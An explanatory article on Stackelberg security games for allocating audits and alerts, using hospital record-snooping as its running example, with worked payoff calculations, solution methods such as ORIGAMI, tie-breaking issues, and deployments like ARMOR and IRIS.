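# Stackelberg security games for allocating audits and alerts

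## Why an auditor gains by announcing a random audit schedule

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a defender who has more to protect than it can watch and an attacker who studies the defences before choosing where, or whether, to strike. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 took an older model of two firms choosing their output at the same time and let one of them move first. In auditing, the defender is an organisation that receives far more record accesses, security alerts or benefit claims than its staff can examine. It can check only a few, and anyone thinking of cheating will adapt to how it chooses them.

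Hospitals are the usual example. A nurse on a night shift may have to open the record of a patient who arrived ten minutes ago, so restricting each record to a short list of people would slow down care. Hospitals therefore give staff wide access and check the logs for misuse afterwards. These logs normally record log-on attempts, the commands a user gives and the files that user opens, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter*.

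In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to "regularly review records of information system activity," which include those logs, and to sanction staff who break security policies (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). It doesn't specify what share of accesses to check or how to choose them. HHS proposed an overhaul in January 2025, the *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), but has not made it final, so the old rule still applies. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the department moved its target date from May 2026 to July 2027. In November 2026 the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic records, was still asking for changes to the draft in *HIPAA Security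 NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). The separate HIPAA Privacy Rule did change that month, and *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) describes changes to patients' access to their own records and to data sharing.

Staff with valid credentials do misuse their access. Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state notified HHS that 23 security guards in its emergency department had used their log-ins to read patients' records, and HHS opened an investigation in May 2018, according to TechTarget's *Medical Record Snooping Case Leads to $240K HIPAA Settlement*. The snooping affected 419 patients, according to *WA Hospital Fined $240K After Nosy ER Guards Probe Patient Records* (Commins, 2023). The hospital agreed to pay $240,000 even though it had reported the snooping itself, and the head of HHS's civil rights office called snooping by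 staff "a recurring issue across the healthcare industry".

### One employee, one record

The model has two players. The auditor, here the hospital's privacy office, moves first and decides how to check. The attacker, here an employee with a valid log-in, then chooses a violation or none. (The auditor is also called the defender, inspector or leader, and the attacker the adversary, inspectee or follower.) A target is anything the attacker may choose to violate, and its audit probability is the chance that a violation on it will be audited. A randomised policy consists of these probabilities. The hospital gives each access a fixed chance of being checked and lets a random draw decide, instead of listing the accesses it will check.

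Take a single employee and a single record, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | Employee refrains | Employee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital does not audit** | hospital 0, employee 0 | hospital −10, employee +1 |
| **Hospital audits** | hospital −1, employee 0 | hospital −6, employee −4 |

The hospital loses 1 in staff time when an audit finds nothing. It loses 10 when it misses a violation, because the story comes out later through a journalist or a regulator. It still loses 6 when it catches a violation, since it has to notify the patient and repair its reputation. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) includes the same kinds of loss in its model of hospital auditing.

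A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If the employee faces an audit probability of *p*, the expected payoff from a violation is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*, and the payoff from refraining is 0. The employee's best response is therefore to violate when *p* is below 0.2 and to refrain when it is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the two choices have equal payoffs.

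Suppose first that the hospital announces nothing and decides each day whether to audit. The standard prediction is then a Nash equilibrium, which *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) defines as a pair of strategies from which neither player benefits by deviating alone. No pair of non-random choices is an equilibrium here. If the employee never violates, audits are a waste, so the hospital drops them and the employee starts violating. If the employee always violates, the hospital audits every time, and the employee then stops.

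In equilibrium, both players randomise and neither gains by switching strategy. The hospital audits with probability 0.2, which leaves the employee indifferent between violating and complying. The employee violates with a probability *q* that leaves the hospital indifferent between auditing and not auditing. The hospital's expected payoff is −1 × (1 − *q*) − 6*q* = −1 − 5*q* if it audits and −10*q* if it does not. These are equal at *q* = 0.2, so the employee violates one time in five and the hospital's average payoff is −2.

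Suppose the hospital now commits to an audit policy, which means that it fixes the policy in advance, lets the attacker know it, and does not change it after the attacker has chosen. The hospital announces an audit probability of 0.21. A violation then gives the employee an expected payoff of 1 − 5 × 0.21 = −0.05, so the employee refrains. The hospital's only losses come from audits that find nothing, and its average payoff is −0.21. Setting audit probabilities high enough that no violation benefits the attacker is called deterrence. The hospital audits about as often as before, but its average loss is nearly ten times smaller.

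The audit rate barely changes, and the whole improvement comes from how the employee behaves. Without commitment, some violations have to occur, because otherwise the hospital would have no reason to audit. An auditor bound by its announcement audits even if it expects no violations. The employee is no worse off, with an average payoff of 0 in both versions of the game.

Announcing an audit rate of exactly 0.2 gives the hospital a still better payoff of −0.2 if the employee complies. But that rate leaves the employee indifferent, and if the employee violates, the hospital gets 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × (−10) = −9.2. Game theorists usually settle the tie by assumption. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the auditor makes its best commitment assuming that an indifferent attacker chooses what is best for the auditor. Pessimistic tie-breaking assumes that such an attacker chooses what is worst for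 the auditor. The favourable assumption is nearly harmless in this game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that in two-by-two games of this kind the tie must go the auditor's way in equilibrium, since the auditor could otherwise raise the audit rate slightly and remove the tie.

The hospital has to announce a random policy. If it commits to auditing every access, it deters the employee at a cost of 1, five times the cost of the random schedule. If it commits to auditing none, its payoff is −10. Checking every fifth access in strict order takes the same staff time as auditing each access with a one-in-five chance, but the employee can predict which accesses will go unchecked and will violate on one of them. Under the random schedule, any access might be audited.

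The auditor also gains by considering what the employee wants. An auditor who planned for the worst possible conduct, whatever the employee's interests, would assume a violation, because a violation always hurts the auditor more than none, and so would audit everything and could guarantee no better than −6. The schedule that loses 0.2 is available only to an auditor who takes into account that the employee has something to lose.

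An auditor who can commit to a random audit schedule never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, provided the attacker breaks ties in the auditor's favour. The auditor can announce the same probabilities it would have played in that equilibrium. The attacker's equilibrium behaviour is still a best response to them, so the auditor gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and it may do better by announcing different probabilities.

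### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the hospital starts dismissing offenders instead of reprimanding them, so that the employee's loss from an audited violation rises from 4 to 9. Without commitment, the harsher penalty does not reduce violations. The employee's expected payoff from a violation is now 1 − 10*p*, so the employee is indifferent at an audit probability of 0.1, and the hospital audits half as often. But the violation rate is the one that makes the hospital indifferent between auditing and not auditing, and the hospital's payoffs have not changed. The employee therefore still violates one time in five, and the hospital still gets −2. This result is called the paradox of penalties.

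If the hospital publicly commits to an audit probability of 0.1, or slightly more, the employee refrains and the cost falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

If an employee gains *g* from an unseen violation and loses *l* from an audited one, the employee is indifferent when the audit probability is *g* / (*g* + *l*). If a fruitless audit costs the hospital *c* and catching a violation instead of missing it saves *s* (here 10 − 6 = 4), the violation rate without commitment is *c* / (*c* + *s*). This rate does not depend on the penalty *l*, so a hospital that cannot commit has to change its own incentives to reduce violations. Halving the cost of a fruitless audit to 0.5, with nothing else changed, would cut the violation rate from 0.2 to about 0.11.

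The paradox depends on the hospital auditing less when the penalty rises. If it raised the penalty and kept auditing at 0.2, violations would stop, because an employee's expected payoff from a violation would be −1. But keeping that rate when there is nothing left to find requires commitment, because an auditor who decides day by day has no reason to do it.

Gary Becker argued in 1968 that society should set its spending on detection and its punishments together, weighing the harm done by crime against the costs of preventing, detecting and punishing it. Blocki and colleagues start from Becker and add the strategic interaction between enforcer and offender. In Becker's framework, a would-be offender uses the chance of capture and the size of the punishment to decide whether the crime is worthwhile, so a severe punishment can replace frequent checks. In the one-employee game, this substitution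 preserves deterrence only if the auditor commits to an audit schedule. Without that commitment, a more severe punishment leads the auditor to check less often, and the crime rate does not change.

Punishment matters most when the audit budget (the number of audits or the staff time available in one period) is tight. If the hospital can check only one access in ten and the employee's loss is 4, no announcement deters the employee, who violates. The hospital then gets −9.6 and gains nothing from commitment. If the loss is 9, the same budget is just enough to deter. A mild reprimand that costs the employee 0.1 would require audits of about 91 per cent of accesses. According to Deutsch and colleagues, Haphuriwat and colleagues similarly concluded from a related model that an inspector will probably have to inspect everything unless it can retaliate heavily, even though partial inspection can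 still deter in theory.

Without commitment, extra staff can also leave an auditor worse off. Deutsch and colleagues worked out every Nash equilibrium of a game in which an inspector divides a limited resource among several sites. They found that the inspector's payoff sometimes falls when its resource grows. As the better-guarded sites become less attractive, the violator moves some violations to a site that the inspector had been able to ignore. An auditor that commits avoids this loss because it can always announce a schedule that leaves the new staff idle. With several targets, it still has to keep track of the attack set, the targets that tie as most attractive to the attacker.

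### From arms inspectors to auditors

The mathematics comes from arms control. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, studied an inspector who had to spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, facing a state that could count the visits and wanted to cheat once without detection. His game was zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side lost, the other gained. Announcing the best random schedule brings no advantage in such a game, because there is no outcome that both sides would rather avoid.

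Michael Maschler changed that assumption in 1966. He pointed out that a detected violation is bad for both sides, since for the inspector it means that the inspection regime has failed. Because both sides want to avoid that outcome, the inspector can gain by moving first. Maschler let the inspector announce a random strategy and commit to it, an arrangement now known as inspector leadership, and found that the inspectee then complies as long as inspections remain. The inspector's probabilities are essentially the same as in the game without an announcement, as they are in the hospital. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose the outcome the inspector prefers, and noted that an inspector who did not trust this could get arbitrarily close to the same payoff by inspecting very slightly more.

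Later authors applied the theory outside arms control. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), also covers auditing and accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

Auditors on a fixed budget can learn from Dresher's version with several periods. Suppose the hospital can afford one audit in two weeks, the employee will violate at most once, and the employee's payoffs are again +1 and −4. The hospital loses 1 from a missed violation and 0.6 from a detected one, the same proportions as before, and the audit itself is already paid for. von Stengel's solution is to audit in the first week with probability 1/6 and otherwise in the second. The employee can violate in the first week, for an average payoff of 5/6 − 4/6 = 1/6, or wait and violate in the second week only if the audit has already happened. Waiting is also worth 1/6, because the audit happens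 in the first week one time in six and the employee can then safely gain 1.

If the hospital decides week by week, the employee violates in the first week with probability 5/7, and the hospital loses about 0.71 on average. If the hospital commits to the same probabilities, the employee does not violate in the first week, and the average loss drops to about 0.17. All of the remaining loss comes from cases where the hospital has used its audit early and the employee knows it. An auditor with a fixed quota therefore has good reason to hide how many audits remain, or to draw audits at a constant rate with no quota to track.

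Von Stengel also shows that the inspector's best probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, not on how many violations have already gone undetected. This suits hospitals well, because they never know that number. He proves that the result holds only when the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it.

### What commitment requires

All these results are theorems about players who know the payoffs and calculate correctly. They apply to a real hospital only if staff know the audit policy, believe it, and see the hospital keep to it.

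Employees can learn the audit policy from its publication or from experience, as when they watch what happens to colleagues over the years. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit mechanism, like a cipher, should give security "despite being publicly known". The employee in the example learns the exact odds but can't exploit them, as long as the result of the random draw stays secret until the employee has acted. Attackers who know the policy only roughly, or not at all, need a different analysis.

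Belief is more fragile, because the auditor's payoff drops sharply at the threshold. Suppose the hospital audits one access in five, but staff have never seen an audit catch anyone and put the rate at 15 per cent. A violation then seems to be worth 1 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.25 to an employee, who goes ahead. The hospital gets −9.2, much worse than the −2 it would have had with no announcement. It can guard against this by auditing slightly more often than the threshold requires. Auditing at 0.25 instead of 0.2 lowers the hospital's payoff by only 0.05, and it still deters an employee who underestimates the rate by nearly a fifth. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that the inspector notifies the inspectee of its procedures and that the procedures look plausible. A promise to examine every access, made by a hospital with two privacy officers,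 would not meet the second assumption.

The announced audit rate is hardest to maintain when the policy is working. Once staff behave, every audit costs 1 and finds nothing, and a manager looking for savings will see that the audit unit has not found a violation all year. Cutting the audits saves 0.2 per access until staff notice, after which the hospital's payoff heads toward −10. To counter this temptation, Maschler proposed a "roulette wheel", a randomiser with verifiable odds that decides in each period, in place of the inspector, whether an inspection takes place. von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall inspection frequency and a public randomiser to carry it out. A hospital's nearest equivalent would be software that selects accesses at the announced rate and keeps a record that an outside body can check.

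A long time horizon may also help make the announced rate credible. A hospital audits for decades while employees come and go, so it has a reputation to protect with future staff. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models roughly this situation, with one lasting inspector facing a population of short-run, boundedly rational potential offenders. In such a setting, skipping an audit saves money today but teaches future staff that the announced rate is not the real one.

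## How the attacker's best response shapes audits spread over many records

When the hospital has many records instead of one, it has to divide a limited number of audits among them. The standard security game has *n* targets and an audit budget smaller than *n*. The attacker learns the audit probability of every target and then chooses one target to violate. Each target has four payoffs: what the attacker and the auditor each get if a violation there goes unchecked, and what each gets if an audit catches it.

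The model assumes that catching a violation is always better for the auditor, and worse for the attacker, than missing it. It also assumes that the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chose and whether the auditor checked it, so the other records the hospital checked that day don't affect them.

This example has one employee and three records, again with illustrative payoffs. The penalty is fixed and is the same for all three records. In the next section, the hospital can choose the penalty.

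| Record | Employee, unaudited | Employee, caught | Hospital, unaudited | Hospital, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a celebrity | 10 | −10 | −12 | −3 |
| B: the employee's former spouse | 6 | −10 | −30 | −6 |
| C: a neighbour | 2 | −10 | −2 | −1 |

The privacy office can afford half an audit per period, meaning one audit every two periods on average.

### Holding the attacker to a given gain

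An attacker receives a payoff of *R* from an unaudited violation and *P* if caught. If the audit probability is *c*, the expected gain from a violation is (1 − *c*)*R* + *cP*, or *R* − *c*(*R* − *P*).

Suppose the auditor wants to hold the attacker to a gain of at most *m*, whichever target the attacker picks. On every target with *R* above *m*, this requires

*c* ≥ (*R* − *m*) / (*R* − *P*).

A target with *R* at or below *m* needs no audits, because the attacker gains at most *m* there even if success is certain. Setting *m* to 0 deters the attacker, and the formula becomes *g* / (*g* + *l*), as in the one-record game.

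Adding up these probabilities gives the audits needed to enforce a given *m*. The total rises as *m* falls, because targets already being audited need higher probabilities and more targets need auditing. The auditor's best schedule has the lowest *m* the budget allows. If the auditor has audits to spare, it can raise the probabilities on all the tied targets together, keeping them tied. The attacker still has the same targets to choose from, but the auditor is now more likely to catch a violation on any of them, so the auditor does better by continuing until the audits run out. The targets that end up giving the attacker exactly *m* are the attack set.

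In the example, if *m* is between 2 and 6, only A and B need audits. The budget condition is then (10 − *m*)/20 + (6 − *m*)/16 = 0.5, which gives *m* = 3.33. The hospital audits A with probability 0.333 and B with probability 0.167, and never audits C. The employee expects 3.33 from A or B and only 2 from C, so the attack set is A and B.

Some more obvious ways of spending the same half audit do worse:

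| Schedule | Audit probabilities (A, B, C) | Employee's expected gains (A, B, C) | Employee's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most tempting record | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 2 | 6 |
| Equal shares | 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 6.67, 3.33, 0 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to *R* | 0.278, 0.167, 0.056 | 4.44, 3.33, 1.33 | 4.44 |
| Formula | 0.333, 0.167, 0 | 3.33, 3.33, 2 | 3.33 |

Auditing only A, the most tempting record, is roughly what an office does when it ranks accesses by risk and works down from the top. This makes A worthless to the employee, who moves to B. Dividing audits equally wastes a third of them on C, which the employee wasn't going to choose. Weighting audits by temptation is better, but it still assigns some to C and too few to A.

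None of these schedules stops the violation. Full deterrence needs 10/20 + 6/16 + 2/12 = 1.04 audits per period, about twice what the hospital has. The first audits reduce the employee's best gain the most, because each further reduction requires lowering the gain on more records at once. The first 0.2 of an audit lowers the best gain from 10 to 6, the next 0.45 lowers it from 6 to 2, and the last 0.39 lowers it from 2 to 0.

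An audit probability of zero for C is correct for this employee, but it would be a mistake for a colleague who cares only about the neighbour, because that colleague could read the record with no risk. How well the schedule works therefore depends on how accurately the auditor estimates what the attacker wants.

### Computing the schedule

With three records, the auditor can work out the best schedule by hand. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm set out the basic method for larger problems in 2006. For each target, the auditor finds the best schedule that would lead the attacker to choose that target. This is a linear program, an optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are straight-line functions of the unknowns, here the audit probabilities. Standard software solves it quickly. The constraints are that the chosen target must give the attacker at least as much as any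 other, that the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and that they add up to no more than the budget. The auditor then uses the best of these schedules.

The hospital has three programs to solve:

- **Employee chooses A.** The hospital wants to audit A as often as possible without making B more attractive. The answer is the schedule above, and the hospital's expected payoff is −12 + 9 × 0.333 = −9.
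- **Employee chooses B.** The same schedule comes out, but the hospital's payoff is −30 + 24 × 0.167 = −26.
- **Employee chooses C.** Both A and B would have to be worth 2 or less to the employee. That takes 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 audits, so the program has no solution.

The hospital picks the first. Conitzer and Korzhyk later showed, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, that the separate programs can be merged into one.

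Solving one program per target takes little compute, but early versions were slow because they listed every possible assignment of guards to targets, about 1.7 × 10¹³ for 100 targets and 10 guards. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) avoids the list by using only the probability that each target is guarded. Those probabilities are enough because the payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded.

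They also gave a faster method, called ORIGAMI, which needs no optimisation software. It sorts the targets by *R* and adds them to the attack set one at a time. For the hospital, it starts with A alone. To add B, it must lower A's value to 6, which takes an audit probability of 4/20 = 0.2 and leaves 0.3 of the budget. Adding C would mean lowering both A and B to 2, which takes 0.65 in total, more than the hospital's budget. So the attack set stays at A and B, and the method divides the remaining 0.3 between them in the ratio 1/20 to 1/16, which keeps their values equal. A gets another 0.133 and B gets 0.167.

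The method can also stop because a target's audit probability has reached 1. For example, an employee who has already resigned might still come out 4 ahead after being caught with record A. Auditing A every time leaves that employee with 4, so there is no point in pushing the payoff from other records below 4. *Designing the Game to Play* (2018) speeds up the search when the attack set is large. Its algorithm first tests an attack set of half the possible size, then keeps halving the remaining range, so a thousand records need about ten tests instead of up to a thousand.

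The auditor still has to turn probabilities into actual audits. With half an audit per period, the auditor can draw one random number between 0 and 1, then audit A if it is below 0.333, B if it is between 0.333 and 0.5, and nothing otherwise. With a budget of several audits, a separate random draw for each record would give the right probabilities, but on some days it would select more records than the staff can audit. Instead, the auditor can lay the probabilities end to end on a line, pick a random starting point within the first unit, and audit the records that lie at that point and at every whole unit after it. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, this always selects exactly two records, each with its intended probability.

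This works when any member of staff can check any record, but it can fail otherwise. Kiekintveld and colleagues describe one guard who may cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. The guard can't cover 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering 2. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) notes that researchers often solve for the probabilities and hope that some real assignment matches them. Its method adds constraints that rule out probabilities no assignment can produce.

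### Ties, and what the hospital has to lose

The formula doesn't include the hospital's losses. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, prove that when each audit can go to any single target, the best schedule depends only on the attacker's payoffs. It is also unique, except in a borderline case where some target's caught payoff *P* equals *m*. B gets no extra audits even though it is by far the most damaging record for the hospital, because moving audits from A to B would make A more attractive, and the employee would choose A with a lower chance of being caught.

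The hospital's losses do affect which of the tied records it wants the employee to choose. Under the computed schedule, A and B are each worth 3.33 to the employee, but the hospital loses an average of 9 from a violation on A and 26 from one on B. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the employee picks A. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, the employee picks B, and the hospital's average loss from a violation is almost three times as large under the same schedule.

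The tie matters here because the employee's gain differs from the patient's harm. In a zero-sum game, the hospital would lose 3.33 whichever tied record the employee chose.

In this example the hospital can settle the tie itself by moving one hundredth of an audit from A to B, which makes the audit probabilities 0.323 and 0.177. The employee now expects 3.53 from A and 3.17 from B, and chooses A. The hospital's payoff is −9.09, which is 0.09 less than if the employee chose A at the tie. A smaller shift would reduce the payoff by less. Under pessimistic tie-breaking there may therefore be no best schedule, since an even smaller shift would always be better.

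Steering also changes what an extra audit is worth. With a budget just under 0.65, the employee still opens A's record and the hospital's payoff is about −8.4. With 0.66, the hospital can audit A at 0.404 and B at 0.256, which makes both records worth slightly less than 2 to the employee. The employee then opens the neighbour's record, which nobody audits, and the hospital loses 2. Because the hospital now catches nobody, a manager who counted only detected violations would conclude that the extra staff time had made things worse.

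Ties are common in these games because a schedule that wastes no audits leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets. Researchers usually justify assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the auditor's favour by noting that a small shift in the schedule would make the attacker strictly prefer the target the auditor wants. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that this works when the auditor can adjust each target separately, but can fail when one unit of protection covers several targets at once. In their example, a defender has one patrol and four permitted routes over four targets. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes favourable tie-breaking, gives the defender −1/3. But every small change to that schedule sends the attacker to a target the defender likes less, and the best payoff available from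 nearby schedules is −2/3. A quite different schedule secures a payoff arbitrarily close to −1/2, so a defender who used the standard solution would choose the wrong schedule.

The same problem could arise in a privacy office that reviews the log for a whole shift or ward at a time, because it can't raise one record's audit probability without raising those of the others in the same log. Guo and colleagues propose planning instead for the best outcome the defender can induce. Such a solution always exists, and computing it is not much harder than computing the usual one.

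The issue also arises in more general models. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) extends the theory to players who care about risk as well as average payoff. An equilibrium with favourable tie-breaking always exists in these games, but the leader may not be able to bring it about. In one example, the leader's optimal commitment relies on the follower choosing the midpoint between two extremes, but after any other commitment the follower chooses one of the extremes.

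### If the attacker cannot see the schedule

This analysis assumes that the attacker knows the audit probabilities, but a new employee may not. The relevant solution is then a Nash equilibrium, and the hospital needs to know whether its audit schedule still makes sense.

For the three records, the hospital uses the same audit probabilities in the Nash equilibrium as when it commits (0.333, 0.167 and 0). But the employee now chooses A about 73 per cent of the time and B about 27 per cent, the mixture that leaves the hospital no reason to move audits from one to the other. The hospital's average payoff is −13.6, against roughly −9 when it can commit and break the employee's tie in its own favour. Commitment is therefore still valuable, but the hospital can choose its audit probabilities without knowing whether the employee is watching.

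Korzhyk and colleagues prove a general version for an attacker who hits one target. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group, then every schedule that is optimal under commitment is also a Nash equilibrium schedule. An office that examines one record per audit meets this coverage condition automatically. The proof shows that both kinds of schedule hold the attacker to the lowest achievable gain. The auditor also can't pick the "wrong" Nash equilibrium, because any of the auditor's equilibrium schedules forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's equilibrium strategies.

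An auditor may be unsure whether the attacker has seen the audit schedule. If a schedule is both optimal under commitment and a Nash schedule, it remains an equilibrium choice whatever the probability that the attacker has seen it, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate that probability.

When one audit covers several records, the defender's best commitment may not be a Nash equilibrium strategy. In one example, a single audit covers either records 1 and 2 or records 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants to violate records 3 or 4. The defender would much rather see a violation on record 1 than on record 2, but the attacker's penalty for being caught is larger on record 1. If the defender audits the first pair more than half the time, the attacker switches to record 2. A defender who can commit therefore audits each pair half the time, for a payoff of 9.5. If the attacker can't see the schedule,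 auditing the first pair less often doesn't help the defender. In the only Nash equilibrium, the defender always audits the first pair and the attacker violates record 2, giving the defender a payoff of −2. If the defender could audit record 2 on its own, the conflict between commitment and equilibrium would disappear.

The result can also fail when the attacker hits several targets at once, even if audits are completely flexible. This seems the more serious problem for hospitals, because someone snooping through records rarely stops at one. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a defender with one audit and an attacker who violates two of three targets. The defender loses 11 if a violation of target 1 goes unnoticed and 10 if an audit catches it, so catching it barely helps. For targets 2 and 3, the defender loses 3 for each missed violation and nothing for a caught one. A defender who can commit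 audits target 1 two thirds of the time to deter the attacker, and loses 5 in total on average. If the attacker can't see the defender's strategy, auditing target 1 has no deterrent effect, so the defender does better auditing the others. In the only Nash equilibrium, target 1 gets no audits, the attacker always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

An auditor who concentrates on a record because a breach there would be disastrous is relying on staff to know about the audits. If they don't know, the audits would be better used on other records.

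Korzhyk and colleagues measured how often the optimal commitment is not a Nash schedule by generating 1,000 random games, each with ten targets, for each of many settings. When the attacker hit one target and each guard covered bundles of two or three targets, the mismatch occurred in fewer than 6 per cent of the games, and the share fell to zero as the number of permitted bundles grew. With two or more simultaneous attacks, the mismatch was common. The payoffs were random integers between −10 and 10, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the mismatch would arise in hospitals.

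The Nash model also assumes more about the attacker than the commitment model does. An employee who has seen the schedule needs only to compare expected gains, but one who hasn't must work out what the hospital will do, which requires knowing the hospital's payoffs too. Korzhyk and colleagues consider that assumption much harder to justify in practice.

### Airport checkpoints and air marshals

Security forces have used schedules of this kind since August 2007, when police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that randomises vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and patrols of bomb-sniffing dogs in its terminals (Pita, Jain and colleagues, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*). ARMOR allows for several types of attacker with different payoffs, which partly addresses the problem of the colleague who wants only record C. In October 2009 the US Federal Air Marshal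 Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights, began using a related program, IRIS, for international flights. Marshals have to fly complete tours and return to base, so the bundling problem described above applies to IRIS but not to ARMOR, whose checkpoints and dog patrols each cover one place.

The police can override ARMOR by forbidding or requiring a checkpoint at a given time, and the program warns them if their constraints produce a checkpoint that the game would make very unlikely. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) report in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that the officers chose not to modify the schedules. This matters because managers who often edit a schedule are no longer following the one they committed to.

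The evidence that the schedules reduce attacks is weak. Jain and colleagues did not run a controlled field trial, which would have required switching between old and new schedules for months at a time while attackers, passenger numbers and world politics stayed the same. Switching would also have changed what attackers saw, and so what they did.

Jain and colleagues compare arrests and seizures at the checkpoints before and after ARMOR. Police recorded 4 drug-related offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, but the number of checkpoints also varied, and they warn against reading too much into the comparison. Even if the number of checkpoints had stayed the same, a rise in detections would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the schedule catches more people, but a schedule that deterred them should eventually catch fewer. The model also used payoffs for terrorists, not for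 people carrying drugs.

Their simulations are more favourable. In ARMOR's own models of the airport, three dog teams on the game's schedule gave the police an average payoff of 1.11 across four games, while six teams spread evenly at random gave −1.47. In simulations of air marshal scheduling that used real flight data and made-up payoffs, coverage spread evenly at random achieved 81 per cent of the game schedule's value in the largest region tested. Jain and colleagues also simulated the airport's previous practice, in which officers never set up the same checkpoint two days running. A simulated attacker who watched for a few weeks could spot and exploit the pattern.

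These simulations score each schedule against an attacker who behaves roughly as the model assumes, so they can't test whether the theory is right. If it is, they show how much an auditor loses by ignoring the attacker's response.

Later systems met practical obstacles that would be familiar to an audit office. The Los Angeles Metro requires tickets but has no barriers to enforce this, so researchers designed random patrols to deter fare evasion. Tambe, Jiang and colleagues report in *Computational Game Theory for Security* that officers kept falling off schedule because lost travellers and arrests interrupted them. The researchers moved the schedules to smartphones, which recalculated them after each interruption.

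There is almost no public evidence on the air marshals' results. The service evaluated IRIS itself and told Jain and colleagues that the system met its requirements, but released no details. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found in *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) that the service assigned marshals only partly on the basis of assessed risk. GAO (2017) reported that the Transportation Security Administration, the marshals' parent agency, had no data on their effectiveness, though it did have data on passenger screening and explosives-detection dogs. By August 2024 the agency had largely carried out GAO's 20 recommendations on the marshals, and GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024) lists one on the effectiveness of aviation security measures as closed. But FEDweek's *IG Questions Value of Deploying Air Marshals for Border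 Service* reports that an inspector general who reviewed the use of marshals at the southwest border between 2019 and 2023 found that the agency had set no measurable baseline goals for their ordinary work, so it couldn't tell how taking marshals off flights had affected aviation security.

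## Hospitals that choose both the audits and the punishment

In the three-record example, an employee caught snooping always lost 10. Real hospitals partly control the size of this loss, because they decide whether to reprimand, suspend or dismiss the employee. In 2013 Blocki and colleagues added this decision to the security game and called the result an audit game. The auditor announces a punishment level *x* along with the audit probabilities, and an employee caught by an audit loses *x* in addition to any other loss from being caught.

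Setting the punishment at *x* also costs the hospital *a·x*, where *a* is a positive constant, even if nobody commits a violation. This cost represents the effects of a fearful workplace, in which staff are less productive and the hospital keeps spare employees in case it has to suspend someone.

Suppose a record has audit probability *c*. As before, the employee gets *R* from an unaudited violation and *P* if caught. The hospital gets *U* from an unaudited violation and *V* from a caught one. The expected payoffs from a violation on that record are:

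- employee: (1 − *c*)*R* + *c*(*P* − *x*)
- hospital: (1 − *c*)*U* + *cV* − *ax*

The auditor again solves one program per record and keeps the best answer. For a candidate record *t*, the program looks for the audit probabilities and the value of *x* that maximise the hospital's payoff from a violation on *t*, under these constraints:

- For every other record *i*, (1 − *c*ᵢ)*R*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ − *x*) ≤ (1 − *c*ₜ)*R*ₜ + *c*ₜ(*P*ₜ − *x*). This makes *t* a best response for the employee.
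- Every audit probability lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to the audit budget, which is a single audit in the 2013 model.
- The punishment level *x* lies between 0 and 1.

A dummy record with all payoffs at zero represents the choice to commit no violation.

The limit of 1 on *x* is only a choice of units. If the harshest available punishment lowers the employee's payoff by 20, dividing all the employee's payoffs by 20 turns a fine of 4 into *x* = 0.2 without changing any decision. The examples below keep the original units.

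### What a fine does to the three records

With a fine of *x*, a caught employee loses 10 + *x*, so the audit probability that removes the employee's expected gain from a record falls to *R* / (*R* + 10 + *x*). A fine of 4 gives 10/24 = 0.417 for the celebrity's record A, 6/20 = 0.3 for the former spouse's record B and 2/16 = 0.125 for the neighbour's record C. Full deterrence then takes 0.84 audits per period instead of 1.04. The hospital has only half an audit per period, so it would need a fine of about 18.45 to deter the employee completely.

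A smaller fine can leave the hospital worse off. Suppose the hospital adds a fine of 4 but keeps its old schedule, which audits A with probability 0.333 and B with probability 0.167. Because the hospital audits A twice as often, the fine lowers the employee's expected payoff by 1.33 for A and by only 0.67 for B. The employee now expects 2 from A and 2.67 from B, so they open B, the former spouse's record. The hospital's payoff from the violation drops from −9 to −26.

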